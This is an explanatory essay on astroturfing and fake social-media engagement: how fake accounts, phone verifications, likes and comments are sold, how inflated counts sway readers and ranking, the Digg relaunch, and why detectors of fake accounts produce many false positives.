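# Astroturfing and Bot-Driven Engagement on Social Platforms: Why Detection Is Hard and Who Gains from Tolerating It

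## What counts as a bot, a fake account or astroturfing

Astroturfing is making a campaign with a hidden organiser look like the spontaneous view of many independent people. On social platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Reddit and X (formerly Twitter), it usually works through engagement, meaning countable actions such as follows, subscriptions, likes, votes, comments, shares and views. The platforms display many of these counts and also use them to decide which posts to show to more people, so anyone who can inflate them gains both apparent popularity and real reach. Some organisers use software, while others use invented personas or pay real people. In public debate, people tend to call all of this "bots", which causes confusion because a student paid to praise a product is not a bot, an earthquake-alert bot is not a fake account, and bots and fake accounts can both exist without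 a campaign.

### Where the word comes from

AstroTurf is a brand of artificial grass, and "grass roots" is a political phrase for support that comes from ordinary people. Barry Popik's *Astroturf (Astroturfing)*, a collection of early uses with their dates, traces the wordplay to Lloyd Bentsen, a Democratic senator from Texas. In August 1985 the Washington Post reported that opponents of an insurance provision had sent him many cards and letters. Bentsen said he could "tell the difference between grass roots and Astro Turf" and called them "generated mail".

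The mail probably came from a campaign described in Time's *Peddling Influence*. Insurers opposed a Treasury plan that threatened the tax breaks on employee benefits. They ran television spots in which an actress played a frightened housewife, rallied their agents with a film called *The Worst Little Horror Story in Taxes*, and sent Congress 7 million preprinted, postage-paid cards. Neither account suggests that anyone forged the cards. Bentsen was mocking the idea that the senders had all decided to write on their own.

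In 1986 the Distilled Spirits Council, a liquor trade group, printed clip-out coupons against higher liquor taxes in newspaper advertisements. Bentsen's office received 190 of them, but a third of the senders had altered the coupon to support the tax. By 1993 a Canadian newspaper was using "astroturfing" to mean campaigns by form letter and preprinted card. In the Congressional Record (1994), Senator Carl Levin described "rent-a-firestorm" campaigns by paid professional lobbyists, which he said people called astroturf lobbying because it was artificially created. He added that the lobbying bill under debate would not require ordinary citizens to register.

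The Christian Science Monitor's *The time-honored practice of Astroturf lobbying* observed that reaching out to likely sympathisers in a legislator's home district is itself a large and sophisticated business, and that the line between it and astroturf is harder to draw than most people think. Bentsen's joke covered any mail that a lobby had generated. The stricter modern sense requires concealment, so a union that sends its members a form letter under its own name is running an ordinary campaign, however mechanical the result.

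### The terms

A social bot is a social media account run wholly or partly by software. Many writers include bad intent in the definition. Ng (2026), in *The Foundations of Cyber Social Agents*, a doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, collects examples such as "malicious automated agents" and objects that they confuse a technology with its harmful uses. Ng's own definition leaves out intent and describes a bot as an automated account that creates, spreads or collects content, or that forms and dissolves relationships with other accounts. This definition is more useful because observers can look for traces of automation, whereas a definition that includes malice requires them to guess the owner's motives.

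A sock puppet is a false persona that a person runs by hand. In an AI agent account, a language model (the kind of software behind chatbots) writes and schedules posts and replies without a person approving each one. Every AI agent account is therefore a social bot, but many social bots, such as those that post weather updates, use no AI.

An inauthentic account misleads others about who or what runs it. "Fake account" is the everyday phrase, but its meaning is less clear than it seems. Moore (2023), in *Fake accounts on social media, epistemic uncertainty*, points out that social media companies first used "fake" and "false" for economic reasons, to separate users who could earn them money from those who could not. Facebook's invalid accounts therefore include second accounts and accounts for non-human entities, so a profile for someone's cat counts as invalid even though it deceives nobody.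 Moore uses a still broader definition, under which a profile is inauthentic if the person associated with it does not operate it by hand. This includes clearly labelled bots.

Fake engagement is engagement that someone buys or automates to raise a count, rather than engagement from an interested person. The term describes the action, whether or not the account is genuine, since a real user can sell likes. X's *Authenticity* (2025), the platform's main policy on the subject, bans practices including buying and selling follows or views, swapping likes by arrangement, and "follow churn", in which a user follows large numbers of accounts, hoping many will follow back, and then unfollows them.

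Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses the term coordinated inauthentic behaviour for groups of accounts that work together while hiding who is behind them. Gleicher (2019), then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, explained in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* that the policy targeted campaigns that seek to manipulate public debate. The company had taken down more than 50 such networks in the previous year. A year later, Gleicher (2020) began publishing cases of deception that did not qualify as coordinated inauthentic behaviour in *Inauthentic Behavior Report*, and acknowledged grey areas between acceptable and deceptive conduct.

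Meta's definition has changed since. According to the change log of Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior*, an early version required only that several accounts or pages act together, with fake accounts central to the operation. A later version added that the operators must mainly seek to manipulate public debate. The current version drops that condition and requires false identities plus "adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic". A network of false personas selling diet pills did not meet the definition while the condition about public debate applied, but it can now, so counts of such networks from different years do not measure quite the same thing.

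### Three separate questions

Most disputes over whether something "is a bot" mix up three questions: whether software runs the account, whether the account misleads people about who or what runs it, and whether somebody pays for or organises the message without the audience being able to tell. Answering one does not answer the others, because all eight combinations of answers can occur.

| Case | Automated? | Misleads about who runs it? | Sponsor or organiser hidden? | Name for it |
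|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman posts her own opinions under her own name | No | No | No | Ordinary use |
| An earthquake-alert bot carries a label and names its owner | Yes | No | No | Social bot |
| A man poses as a doctor for his own amusement | No | Yes | No | Sock puppet |
| A real customer takes secret payment to praise a product | No | No | Yes | Hidden advertising; astroturfing if many do it |
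| An unlabelled chatbot poses as a student to win its owner followers | Yes | Yes | No | AI agent account, inauthentic |
| A labelled bot mentions a brand, whose maker secretly pays the bot's named owner | Yes | No | Yes | Social bot with hidden advertising |
| Staff of a publicity firm play fifty invented residents who want a new stadium | No | Yes | Yes | Sock puppets; astroturfing |
| AI agent accounts play the same fifty residents | Yes | Yes | Yes | AI agent accounts; astroturfing |

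The questions are logically independent, but in practice their answers tend to go together, because an organiser who wants to simulate fifty residents will find software cheaper than staff. People therefore take evidence of automation as evidence of a plot. But a detector that looks only for automation will flag the earthquake bot and miss the publicity firm.

### Hard cases

Labelled helper bots don't fit well with any definition of a bot that includes malice, but X's rules allow them. X's *About automated account labels* gives the examples of accounts that help people find vaccine appointments and systems that warn of disasters. According to X's guide for developers, a developer who runs such a bot through X's API, the interface that outside software uses to read and post, must switch on an "Automated" label, name the operator in the profile and link to an account that a human manages.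 The bot may reply only to people who engaged with it first, once per interaction, and must stop when they ask. One owner may run several bots if they do different jobs. For example, X's *Automation rules* approve separate accounts that announce the Hubble Space Telescope's passes over San Francisco and over Hong Kong. Reddit also labels the bots it permits. X accepts openly automated posts and replies, but it bans all automated likes and treats them as fake engagement even when the owner discloses the automation.

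Suppose next that a singer's fans agree to post about a new album at eight in the evening. Their timing looks automated, yet each fan runs her own account and means what she writes, so their behaviour is coordinated but not inauthentic. X expressly allows people to coordinate "authentically" for or against a cause. The same policy bans arrangements to exchange likes, reposts, poll votes or follows, so the fans may agree to post about the album but not to like one another's posts. Meta's definition of "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" requires false identities, so it does not cover the fans.

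Using genuine identities has not always protected groups from enforcement on Meta's platforms, though. According to The Nation Thailand's *Facebook announces new policy against coordinated social harm* (2021), the company created a rule for groups that spread misinformation or hate together without breaking its standards on inauthenticity. It used the rule the same day against much of a German network that promoted Querdenken, a movement opposed to covid-19 restrictions. Scholars have also adopted Meta's vocabulary for their own detection work. *Navigating Coordination and Inauthentic Behaviour* (Giglietto, Graham and Righetti, 2026) warns that such detection can produce false positives and silence legitimate activism. Fans and protesters are obvious groups it could wrongly flag.

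Paid human commenters are hard to classify as fake accounts. A student who is paid to leave fifty admiring comments under her own name has a real account and writes every comment herself. X still forbids this, because its policy bars users from compensating others to inflate replies, likes or views. Meta's current policy on inauthentic behaviour focuses on false identities and does not clearly cover her. A paid post that is labelled as paid is an advertisement. X added a "Paid Partnership" label in March 2026, which *Social media platform X adds built-in disclosure tool for ads* (Çelebi, 2026) describes as a way for creators to meet the disclosure rules of the US Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection regulator. If fifty students are paid to praise the same product and don't disclose the payment, they are astroturfing, even though they use their real names.

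A person who asks a chatbot for a comment, reads it and posts it is not running an AI agent account, because she decides what to post. This boundary depends on approval, which is a matter of degree. Somebody who clicks "post" on three hundred suggestions an hour approves them in name only. X's rules depend instead on whether the posting is automated. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that in February 2026 X began to block automated replies unless the original author had invited them by a mention or a quote, but did not restrict manual replies. An AI reply bot needs X's written approval in advance, while a person who pastes in the same sentences needs no approval, at least until the volume amounts to spam.

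Other measures are based on the text or image rather than on who posted it. X was testing automatic tags for posts that AI may have generated (Hutchinson, 2026, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*). In July 2026, LinkedIn gave its users a button to report a post that "seems like AI slop" (Gupta, 2026, *Seven platforms just agreed on one rule*). Neither measure can distinguish an account run by an AI agent from a person who writes with a chatbot, because the text may be identical.

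A private second account is not necessarily inauthentic, because withholding a name differs from giving a false impression. Someone who posts about herons as "birdwatcher88" makes no claim about who she is, and Moore would count the account as an "alter ego", an authentic account under a pseudonym. Moore also sees a benefit in separate accounts, which let people keep different parts of their lives apart. Platforms have different rules on second accounts and pseudonyms. X lets one person run up to ten accounts for different purposes and explicitly permits a pseudonymous account beside a personal one. Snapchat's terms, as Moore reports them, forbid a second account but do not require a real name, while Facebook expects the name a person uses in everyday life. Earlier versions of Meta's policy on inauthentic behaviour also banned multiple Facebook accounts outright, but the current version of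 that policy omits the ban. Even on X, the birdwatcher's second account becomes a sock puppet if she uses it to praise her first while posing as a stranger.

Companies' own AI characters, including some run by the platforms, are automated by design, and whether they mislead depends on how they are labelled. Instagram introduced an "AI creator" label in May 2026 and at first promised that using it would not affect an account's distribution. MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label* reported that by August, accounts built around an AI persona had to carry an "AI-generated profile" label or lose recommendations, and with them much of their chance to earn money. Creators who use AI tools but appear as themselves are exempt. Facebook followed in December with an "AI-generated Page" label, which *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated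 Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes as a marker for pages that feature an AI-generated person in place of a real one. Such a label discloses that the person is synthetic but does not by itself disclose who writes the lines, so a correctly labelled character can still have a hidden sponsor, such as a shampoo manufacturer.

### How platforms earn money, and what the counts measure

Most large platforms give their service away and sell advertising. The basic unit is the impression, one showing of one advertisement to one user. When somebody opens the app, the platform's software holds an automatic auction for each advertising slot among the companies that want to reach that sort of person. Each bids what a view, a click or a purchase is worth to it, the software typically weights the bids by how likely this user is to respond, and the winner's advertisement appears, all in a fraction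 of a second. Advertising revenue is then roughly a product of three numbers:

revenue = active users × impressions per user × average price per impression

In a hypothetical example, a platform with 100 million daily users who each see 30 advertisements at half a cent apiece would bring in $15 million a day. More users, or users who stay longer, give the platform more advertising slots to sell. In its annual report for 2020, which Moore quotes, Facebook called the size of its user base and its level of engagement "critical to our success".

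Active users are the accounts or people that a platform reports as using it in a day or a month. Each company counts them from its own records of account activity, and the definition of "user" varies. Facebook's users are meant to be unique people, while Twitter allowed one person to have several accounts and also allowed accounts that belonged to no person. An account can also count as active without any action by its user. Twitter's annual report for 2013 separately identified active users whose applications contacted its servers automatically, "with no user action involved". Anyone who quotes a prevalence, the share of a total that is inauthentic at a given time, therefore has to say which total they are using.

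The public counts are the followers on a profile, the subscribers to a channel, and the likes and views under a post. Advertisers do not pay the platform for these directly, but readers take them as signs of popularity, and ranking software uses them, among many other signals, to decide what to show next. A fake account can raise the public counts without changing billed impressions or the active-user figure. For example, a bot that works through an API never opens a feed, so it sees no advertisements, but its repost still adds to the total under the post. A bot that drives an ordinary browser or a real phone can load advertisements, so it may also be counted in billed impressions and active users.

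## How fake accounts and comments are made and how they inflate the counts

Most platforms make new users confirm a phone number, so some sellers offer the use of phone numbers to people creating fake accounts. Others sell finished accounts, or the likes, followers and comments that such accounts deliver. A person who wants a post to look popular usually just buys the engagement and never handles the fake accounts.

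### Phone numbers

In SMS verification, the platform texts a code to a phone number and the new user types it in. The check relies on phone numbers taking money and effort to get, so that a thousand accounts require a thousand numbers. Sellers get round it with SIM farms, which are banks of equipment holding thousands of SIM cards, or with virtual numbers from business phone services. They receive the code and pass it to the customer for a fee. One SIM card can be used on hundreds of platforms. Cambridge researcher Anton Dek explained in the university's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* that sellers recover the cost of the card on popular apps such as Facebook and Telegram, then profit from all the others.

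*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of these verifications for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms, including social networks, dating apps, shops and cryptocurrency exchanges. The team found seventeen sellers, ranked them by web traffic and based the index on four of the larger ones. The price is an average that gives more weight to prices at which sellers have more verifications in stock, according to the index's *Methodology* page.

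These are average prices across all countries for the year to July 2025. The Facebook figure comes from *How much does an army of bots cost?*, The Star's news report on the index.

| Platform | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|
| WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Telegram | $0.89 |
| Amazon | $0.12 |
| TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| Facebook, Grindr, Shopify | $0.08 |

Prices vary far more by country. A verification with a Japanese number cost $4.93 on average and an Australian one $3.24, against $0.63 for Germany, $0.26 for the United States, $0.10 for Britain and $0.08 for Russia. The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards there and to rules that require photo ID. If this is right, a government can make fake accounts more expensive by regulating SIM cards. But the higher price only deters buyers who need a number from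 that country. Other users on Facebook or Instagram generally cannot see where an account was registered, so someone targeting Japanese readers can use a Russian number at a sixtieth of the price.

The same difference between platforms shows up before elections. The researchers looked at eight large platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections held between summer 2024 and summer 2025. The price of a verification rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, but they found no link between prices and elections on platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so an operator who wants to pass as a local voter needs a local number. The researchers think this demand pushes up the price. That explanation is plausible, but they could see only prices and stocks, not who was buying or why. The increase is also small,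 adding about $150 to the cost of a thousand accounts at the average WhatsApp price.

Buying a code does not guarantee a working account. The researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts and succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and more than 90% of the time with another. Dek attributes much of the gap to virtual numbers, which often carry data identifying them as business lines and which many platforms now block. A number on a physical SIM card looks like any other customer's. In *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers*, WhatsApp told Reuters that it also screens users by technical and behavioural signals. One seller objected to the term "gray market" and said its customers included software testers, marketers and people protecting their personal data. The index therefore covers only the cost of passing one check, and leaves out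 the cost of an account that survives and the number of buyers who mean harm.

### Accounts and engagement

People who don't want to register accounts themselves can buy them ready-made. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), a report on test purchases for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, found that accounts on Instagram and X were the cheapest, at around one euro cent each. That is less than the average price of a verification, probably because sellers register accounts in bulk and use the cheapest phone numbers.

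Buyers get most fake engagement from "panels", web shops that sell likes, followers, views and comments, usually by the thousand. Nevado-Catalán, Pastrana and colleagues (2023), in *An analysis of fake social media engagement services*, recorded the price lists of 58 panels every day from March to August 2020 and found 294 kinds of service for 59 platforms. Many panels were resellers, and some copied another panel's product descriptions, spelling mistakes included, and changed only the price. Six panels sold what appeared to be the same fake Google reviews at different prices. Some sold complete panels, with hosting and a storefront, to aspiring resellers. Earlier researchers had traced much of the supply to botnets, networks of devices under one operator's control. Shutting down a panel may therefore leave the accounts behind it untouched.

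Sellers offer options that make the growth look natural. Buyers can have followers arrive gradually, and some sellers replace any that the platform deletes in the following weeks. Buyers can also choose the accounts' country and, on Instagram, their gender. These choices raise the price, and YouTube comments from American accounts cost about three and a half times as much as comments with no stated country. Nevado-Catalán and colleagues studied listings without buying anything, so they could not tell whether a "high-quality" follower was any better than an ordinary one.

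Sellers can profit at these prices only if they use each account for many customers. In 2020 the median price of an Instagram follower was just under half a cent. If an account cost its seller ten cents to verify, it would have to follow more than twenty customers to earn that back. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues observed this reuse in the accounts that delivered their orders, which were also promoting cryptocurrency scams, commercial products and politicians from several countries. A fake follower therefore tends to engage with an odd mix of subjects, which is one of the few traces it leaves.

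### Comments and conversations

Comments used to be harder to fake than likes because a believable comment has to fit the post, while software can easily repeat a click. In 2020 a thousand YouTube comments cost a median of $42, compared with $9 for a thousand likes. Nevado-Catalán and colleagues thought custom comments probably needed some human work, and wondered what would happen to the market once software could write convincing text.

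Software can now write and publish posts for fake accounts. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues built a system in which a language model wrote posts, other AI tools made the pictures and videos, and a scheduling service published everything on their fake accounts. After the initial setup, nobody had to approve or publish anything by hand. They estimated that €10 would pay for thousands of AI-generated images or hundreds of videos. Text costs even less to generate, so most of the remaining expense and effort of running a fake commenter goes into getting the account and keeping it from being deleted.

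Language models make fake comments more varied as well as cheaper. Older networks often repeated the same few sentences, so their comments were easy to match with one another. A model can phrase the same opinion differently every time, in the thread's language, and answer replies. The University of Cambridge's description of the index mentions a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations.

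For the NATO centre's report, Cyabra, a company that sells tools for detecting fake accounts, compared fake accounts from 2018 to 2023 with newer ones. The older accounts mostly posted on their own pages, added hashtags and boosted one another, so few real people saw them. The newer ones comment under posts by journalists, influencers and public figures. Software finds a busy discussion and a model writes a short reply that suits its topic and tone, so the fake comment reaches an audience that somebody else built. After Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025, Cyabra examined 3,622 profiles in the online discussion and judged 22% of them inauthentic. Cyabra's analysts checked the comparison by hand, but the 22% depends on proprietary software and outsiders cannot easily verify it. The change in behaviour is better supported than the percentage, since a comment under a popular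 post would clearly reach more people than a post on a page with no audience.

### How counts persuade people

As well as persuading readers and feeding the ranking software, a count can determine what a creator earns.

It is hard to measure how much vote counts sway readers, because a comment with many votes may simply be a good comment. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, in *Social influence bias* (2013), avoided this problem by assigning votes at random. Over five months on an unnamed news-discussion site, they gave some new comments one up-vote, gave others one down-vote, and left the rest alone, covering 101,281 comments in all. According to MIT News, the next person to see a comment with the planted up-vote was 32% more likely to up-vote it than the next person to see an untouched comment. Comments with a planted up-vote also finished with ratings 25% higher on average.

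Planted down-votes, by contrast, drew some further down-votes but also up-votes from readers who seemed to want to correct an unfair score, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The effect of planted up-votes appeared for politics, business, and culture and society, but not for economics, IT, "fun" or general news, and the researchers did not know why.

The extra votes could have come from people who changed their minds or from a different group of people deciding to vote. In his summary of the work, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, Taylor (2013) explained that the team could separate the two because it observed the same users repeatedly. The planted votes drew more people into voting, but there was little sign that they drew in more favourable voters. The share of up-votes rose within groups of similar users, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion. Duncan Watts,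 a sociologist at Microsoft who had run earlier experiments on social influence, told MIT News that the site might have an unusually positive culture, in which case the result might not hold elsewhere.

Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, tested something similar on Reddit between September 2013 and January 2014. A program randomly gave 93,019 new posts an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote, after a delay of up to an hour, and checked the scores four days later. They ran a second test on comments. After they subtracted their own vote, posts with the planted up-vote ended 11% higher on average, and their chance of passing 2,000 points was 24.6% greater. The planted up-vote did not reliably raise comment scores, although Muchnik and colleagues had found their effect there. Planted down-votes cut final scores by 5% for posts and 37% for comments.

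The later experiment supports the claim that one fake up-vote can bring real ones, but its results differ from the earlier ones on where this happens and whether readers correct unfair down-votes. The site that Muchnik and colleagues used ordered comments by time alone, so a vote could influence people only by being visible. Reddit moved posts and comments up or down according to their scores, so the 11% combines the effects of persuasion and better placement.

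*Social Influence in Social Advertising* (Huang and Lin, 2026) describes a third test, a field experiment on WeChat, the Chinese messaging and social app. Users saw an advertisement with no likes, one like, or all the likes it had collected. Huang and Lin analysed more than 5.5 million showings of 82 advertisements, according to HKUST (2025), the Hong Kong university where Lin teaches. A single visible like raised the rates of liking and clicking by nearly one percentage point, which is substantial because so few people respond to advertisements at all. Huang and Lin also found that likes affect the two actions differently. Pressing "like" tells friends something about the user, whereas clicking to learn more need not, so a shampoo seller cannot assume that more likes will bring proportionally more customers.

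These experiments measured votes, likes and clicks, mostly after a single planted signal. They show that the first few signs of approval matter, and a buyer can supply those very cheaply. They don't show that a reader who sees ten thousand likes will believe a political claim or buy a product.

### How counts affect ranking and pay

On Reddit in 2013, posts with a higher score (up-votes minus down-votes) appeared higher on the page. Comments were ranked the same way, and by default readers saw only the top 200 in a thread, so any comment below those was practically invisible. Glenski and Weninger describe a loop in which well-rated items become more visible and then collect more ratings. They cite an experiment by Lerman and Hogg in which ordering items by popularity produced inconsistent results because small early differences in votes grew into large ones.

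Music Lab, an earlier experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts, found that early popularity also snowballed for songs, and that a song's quality only partly determined its success. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) reproduced the pattern with AI-generated images. Chance plays a large part in who gets the early lead, and buying engagement is a way to secure that lead.

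Sellers clearly think buyers care about ranking. Some panels offered Instagram "power likes" from verified or popular accounts at $0.25 each, about 175 times the median price of an ordinary like. They justified the price by saying that Instagram's recommendation software gives more weight to such accounts. Nevado-Catalán and colleagues did not test this claim, and buyers cannot easily test it.

Counts can also turn directly into income. On Twitch, a live-streaming site, viewers can subscribe to a channel for about $5, and the streamer receives part of the fee. Nevado-Catalán and colleagues found subscriptions on sale for $1.50 to $3. A streamer whose share is 40% receives $2 per subscription, so she makes 50 cents on each one she buys for $1.50. Amazon Prime members can subscribe to one channel at no extra cost while Amazon still pays the streamer, which may explain the low prices. The researchers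 considered the scheme plausible but had not caught anyone using it.

Buying views can be profitable on any platform that pays creators by the view. At the 2020 median price of $2.10 per thousand YouTube views, a creator who earned more than that per thousand would profit if the platform failed to notice. Advertisers pay different rates in different countries, and the panels that sell views let buyers choose which country the views come from. In *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a 'thriving underground market', study finds*, Min pointed out that large platforms have begun paying users for engagement, which may encourage users to fake it.

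### How a small purchase brings real attention

Suppose a restaurant owner posts a glowing review of her own restaurant in a local forum at noon. A dozen other posts appear in the same hour, with between one and five votes each. She buys 30 votes, and the seller's accounts deliver them over twenty minutes. The forum sorts posts by score, so hers moves to the top. People who open the forum at half past twelve see the review first. Some vote for it because they like the restaurant, and others because 30 people already seem to like it. By evening the post has 200 votes, of which 170 are real. If the forum finds and deletes the 30 fake votes, the review still has 170, and several thousand people have already read it.

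A simple model shows when this works. Suppose that every vote, real or bought, makes the forum show the post to more people, and that those people add r votes on average. If the owner buys B votes, the first wave of new readers adds B × r real votes, the next wave adds B × r², and so on. As long as r is below 1, the total settles at:

real votes gained = B × r ÷ (1 − r)

With 100 bought votes and a dull post, for which r is 0.1, she gains about 11 real votes. If r is 0.5 she gains 100, and if r is 0.8 she gains 400. If the high count also makes each reader a tenth more likely to vote, an r of 0.8 rises to 0.88 and the gain rises to about 730. The effects of persuasion and ranking therefore multiply, and a little persuasion helps most when a post is already fairly appealing. If r is above 1, the post will keep spreading until it runs out of interested readers, and the bought votes mainly keep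 it from being buried before anyone sees it.

Real platforms are more complicated than this model. Most rank posts lower as they age, many try to discount suspicious votes, and video sites also consider how long people watch. Bought engagement can even hurt a channel on video sites. A thousand fake subscribers will not watch the next video, and a platform that first tests a video on a channel's subscribers could treat the lack of views as a sign that the video is bad. Still, the model explains why buyers concentrate on the first hours of a post and why deleting fake votes a month later does little to reverse their effect.

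### What it costs to look popular

Suppose somebody opens a YouTube channel and, to make it look established, buys 1,000 subscribers, then 10,000 views, 500 likes and 50 comments for her first video. The table uses prices that Nevado-Catalán and colleagues collected in 2020. A quarter of listings cost less than the low price, and a quarter cost more than the high price.

| Purchase | Low price | Median price | High price |
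|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 subscribers | $10.80 | $16.52 | $22.80 |
| 10,000 views | $13.50 | $21.00 | $30.00 |
| 500 likes | $2.50 | $4.50 | $6.78 |
| 50 comments | $1.48 | $2.10 | $3.11 |
| Total | $28.28 | $44.12 | $62.69 |

A similar start on Instagram would have been cheaper. At median prices, 1,000 followers, 500 likes and 20 comments came to less than $6.

The cost still appears trivial in newer figures. According to the index's methodology page, which cites a NATO centre report for 2022 and 2023, €10 bought 90,000 views, 10,000 likes or 200 comments. Comments therefore cost about the same as in 2020 and likes much less, although the two sources cover different mixes of platforms. In late 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that €10 would buy 156,000 views on X, although other engagement there had become more expensive. The true cost is somewhat higher than the listed prices,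 because some orders never arrive in full and platforms delete part of what does. Some sellers also set minimum orders, so a buyer may not be able to order just 50 comments. Even if half of everything disappeared and the buyer had to order it all twice, the YouTube channel would cost less than $100.

### Digg

Digg is an example of a site whose own managers stopped trusting its votes. Kevin Rose started it in 2004 as a site where users voted links onto the front page. It once drew around 40 million visitors a month, but it declined and changed hands in 2012. In 2025 Rose bought it back with Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of its old rival Reddit. They knew that bots would be a problem. According to 9to5Mac, the company had promised to combine several signs of genuine participation, and some communities might ask members to prove they owned a product before discussing it.

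The new Digg opened to the public on 14 January 2026 and closed on 14 March, according to TechSpot (2026). In Digg's *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026), the chief executive, Justin Mezzell, wrote that spammers arrived within hours because they had noticed that Google still treated Digg as a trustworthy site. A link posted there could therefore lift the spammer's own pages in search results. AI agents and other automated accounts followed. Digg banned tens of thousands of accounts and used both its own tools and outside vendors, but could not keep up. Mezzell wrote that a community platform loses its foundation when its votes and comments may be fake.

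New sites are easier to distort than large ones. If the top link on a front page gets 40 votes from real users, 50 fake accounts can push a different link above it. The same 50 accounts would rarely matter on Reddit. Fake accounts are also harder to tell from real newcomers on a new site, because nearly everyone has just joined and has little history there.

Digg also gave reasons other than bots. Mezzell wrote that the company had underestimated how attached people were to their existing communities, and that offering an alternative to the big platforms was a race Digg "was never going to win". Singh (2026), in the Reuters report *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge*, cited both bots and Digg's failure to find product-market fit, meaning a product that enough people want. The company's shorter announcement, as quoted by Daily Dot, blamed product-market fit. Digg published no estimate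 of how many votes were fake, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would have survived without the bots. Bots may also have made product-market fit harder to find, because few people will leave a lively community for a new one full of spam.

Digg has since returned as a site that collects news about AI. Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news* reported that the site began by following 1,000 people in AI research, investment and media, whom it picked using their connections on X. Rose did not explain how the new version would keep bots out.

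## Why a single fake account is hard to identify

Digg banned tens of thousands of accounts and still could not trust the votes that remained. Larger platforms also have to separate fake accounts from genuine ones, which engineers treat as a classification problem. Software scores each account using whatever it can observe about it, and flags the account if the score passes a chosen threshold. A lower threshold misses fewer fakes but flags more real people by mistake (false positives).

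A high catch rate means little by itself. In *TRACE-Bot*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested BotRuler, an older rule-based program, on a set of accounts that was half bots and half people. BotRuler caught 99.9% of the bots but also flagged about nine in ten of the people. It classified only 54% of the accounts correctly, while random guessing would average 50%.

The best-known public detector is Botometer, which researchers at Indiana University built to rate Twitter accounts. It is a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees, each a series of yes/no questions about the account. The researchers trained it on accounts already labelled "bot" or "human" to find which of more than 1,000 features separated the two groups. Anyone could enter an account name and get a score from 0 to 5. Academics relied on these scores to study elections, vaccines and false news. A Google Scholar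 search for the tool's names in May 2022 returned 1,720 results, according to *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022).

### What a detector can look at

The easiest evidence to collect is the account's profile, which shows when it was created, its name, picture and biography, how often it has posted, and how many accounts it follows and is followed by. Wang and colleagues describe a bot with the display name "BTC Hope", an unrelated user name, a biography full of cryptocurrency hashtags and very few followers for the number of accounts it followed. But a real newcomer interested in Bitcoin could have the same profile.

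Timing and habits are harder to judge by eye. TRACE-Bot, Wang and colleagues' detector, records each account's history as a string of letters, with O for an original post, R for a repost and P for a reply, and shrinks the string with a standard compression program. An account that repeatedly posts once and then reposts twice produces ORRORRORR, which compresses to very little, while the irregular habits of most people compress less. But some people are as regular as software. A pensioner who opens the app every morning only to repost her favourite newspaper produces a long row of Rs, which also compresses to very little.

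Text detectors work in two main ways. Some need no training examples and measure how predictable the wording is, because a language model tends to produce words that another language model would predict. Others learn from samples of human and AI writing. Short posts contain little text for either kind to analyse. OpenAI withdrew its tool for recognising AI text because it was unreliable, as Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*. An account that only likes, follows or votes writes nothing, so text detectors can't detect much of what the panels sell.

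Network evidence shows whom an account follows, who follows it back and whose posts it repeats. Fake accounts have often followed one another in dense clusters, or followed many people who never followed back. But finding a cluster means comparing many accounts rather than judging one, and outsiders now have trouble getting the data. Trokhymovych and colleagues write that platforms have made it difficult to obtain anything beyond the content of posts.

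Only the platform has device and login data, including the phone number behind an account, the device and internet address used for each login, and whether anybody touched the screen. In February 2026 Nikita Bier, X's head of product, warned that X might suspend accounts if no human was tapping on the screen, according to PiunikaWeb. Such evidence can be very strong. For example, two hundred accounts that log in from one phone probably have one owner, however natural their posts look. But it can also have innocent explanations, because families share tablets, mobile networks can put thousands of customers behind one internet address, and a shop owner who schedules her posts through other software doesn't tap the screen in the platform's app to publish them.

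Academic detectors work mostly from public profiles and posts, which is less data than the platforms have, so their failures don't prove that the platforms' detectors do equally badly. Nobody outside can check, because the companies keep their detectors secret.

### Why a good detector still flags so many people

Suppose a platform has 100 million accounts and 5% of them are fake. Its detector catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags only 1% of real accounts. It will flag 4.75 million of the 5 million fakes, but also 950,000 of the 95 million real accounts. Of the 5.7 million accounts it flags, one in six belongs to a real person.

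The detector is right about 99 of every 100 real people, yet a sixth of the accounts it flags belong to real people. Real people outnumber fakes nineteen to one, so a small error rate among them produces many wrong flags. The share of flags that are wrong depends on the base rate, meaning how common fakes are in the population being screened. The table changes only the base rate, with the same detector and the same 100 million accounts.

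| Share of accounts that are fake | Fakes flagged | People flagged | Share of flags that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19 million | 800,000 | 4% |
| 5% | 4.75 million | 950,000 | 17% |
| 1% | 950,000 | 990,000 | 51% |
| 0.1% | 95,000 | 999,000 | 91% |

In general, if p is the share of accounts that are fake, c the share of fakes that the detector catches and w the share of people whom it wrongly flags:

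share of flags that are mistakes = w(1 − p) ÷ [w(1 − p) + cp]

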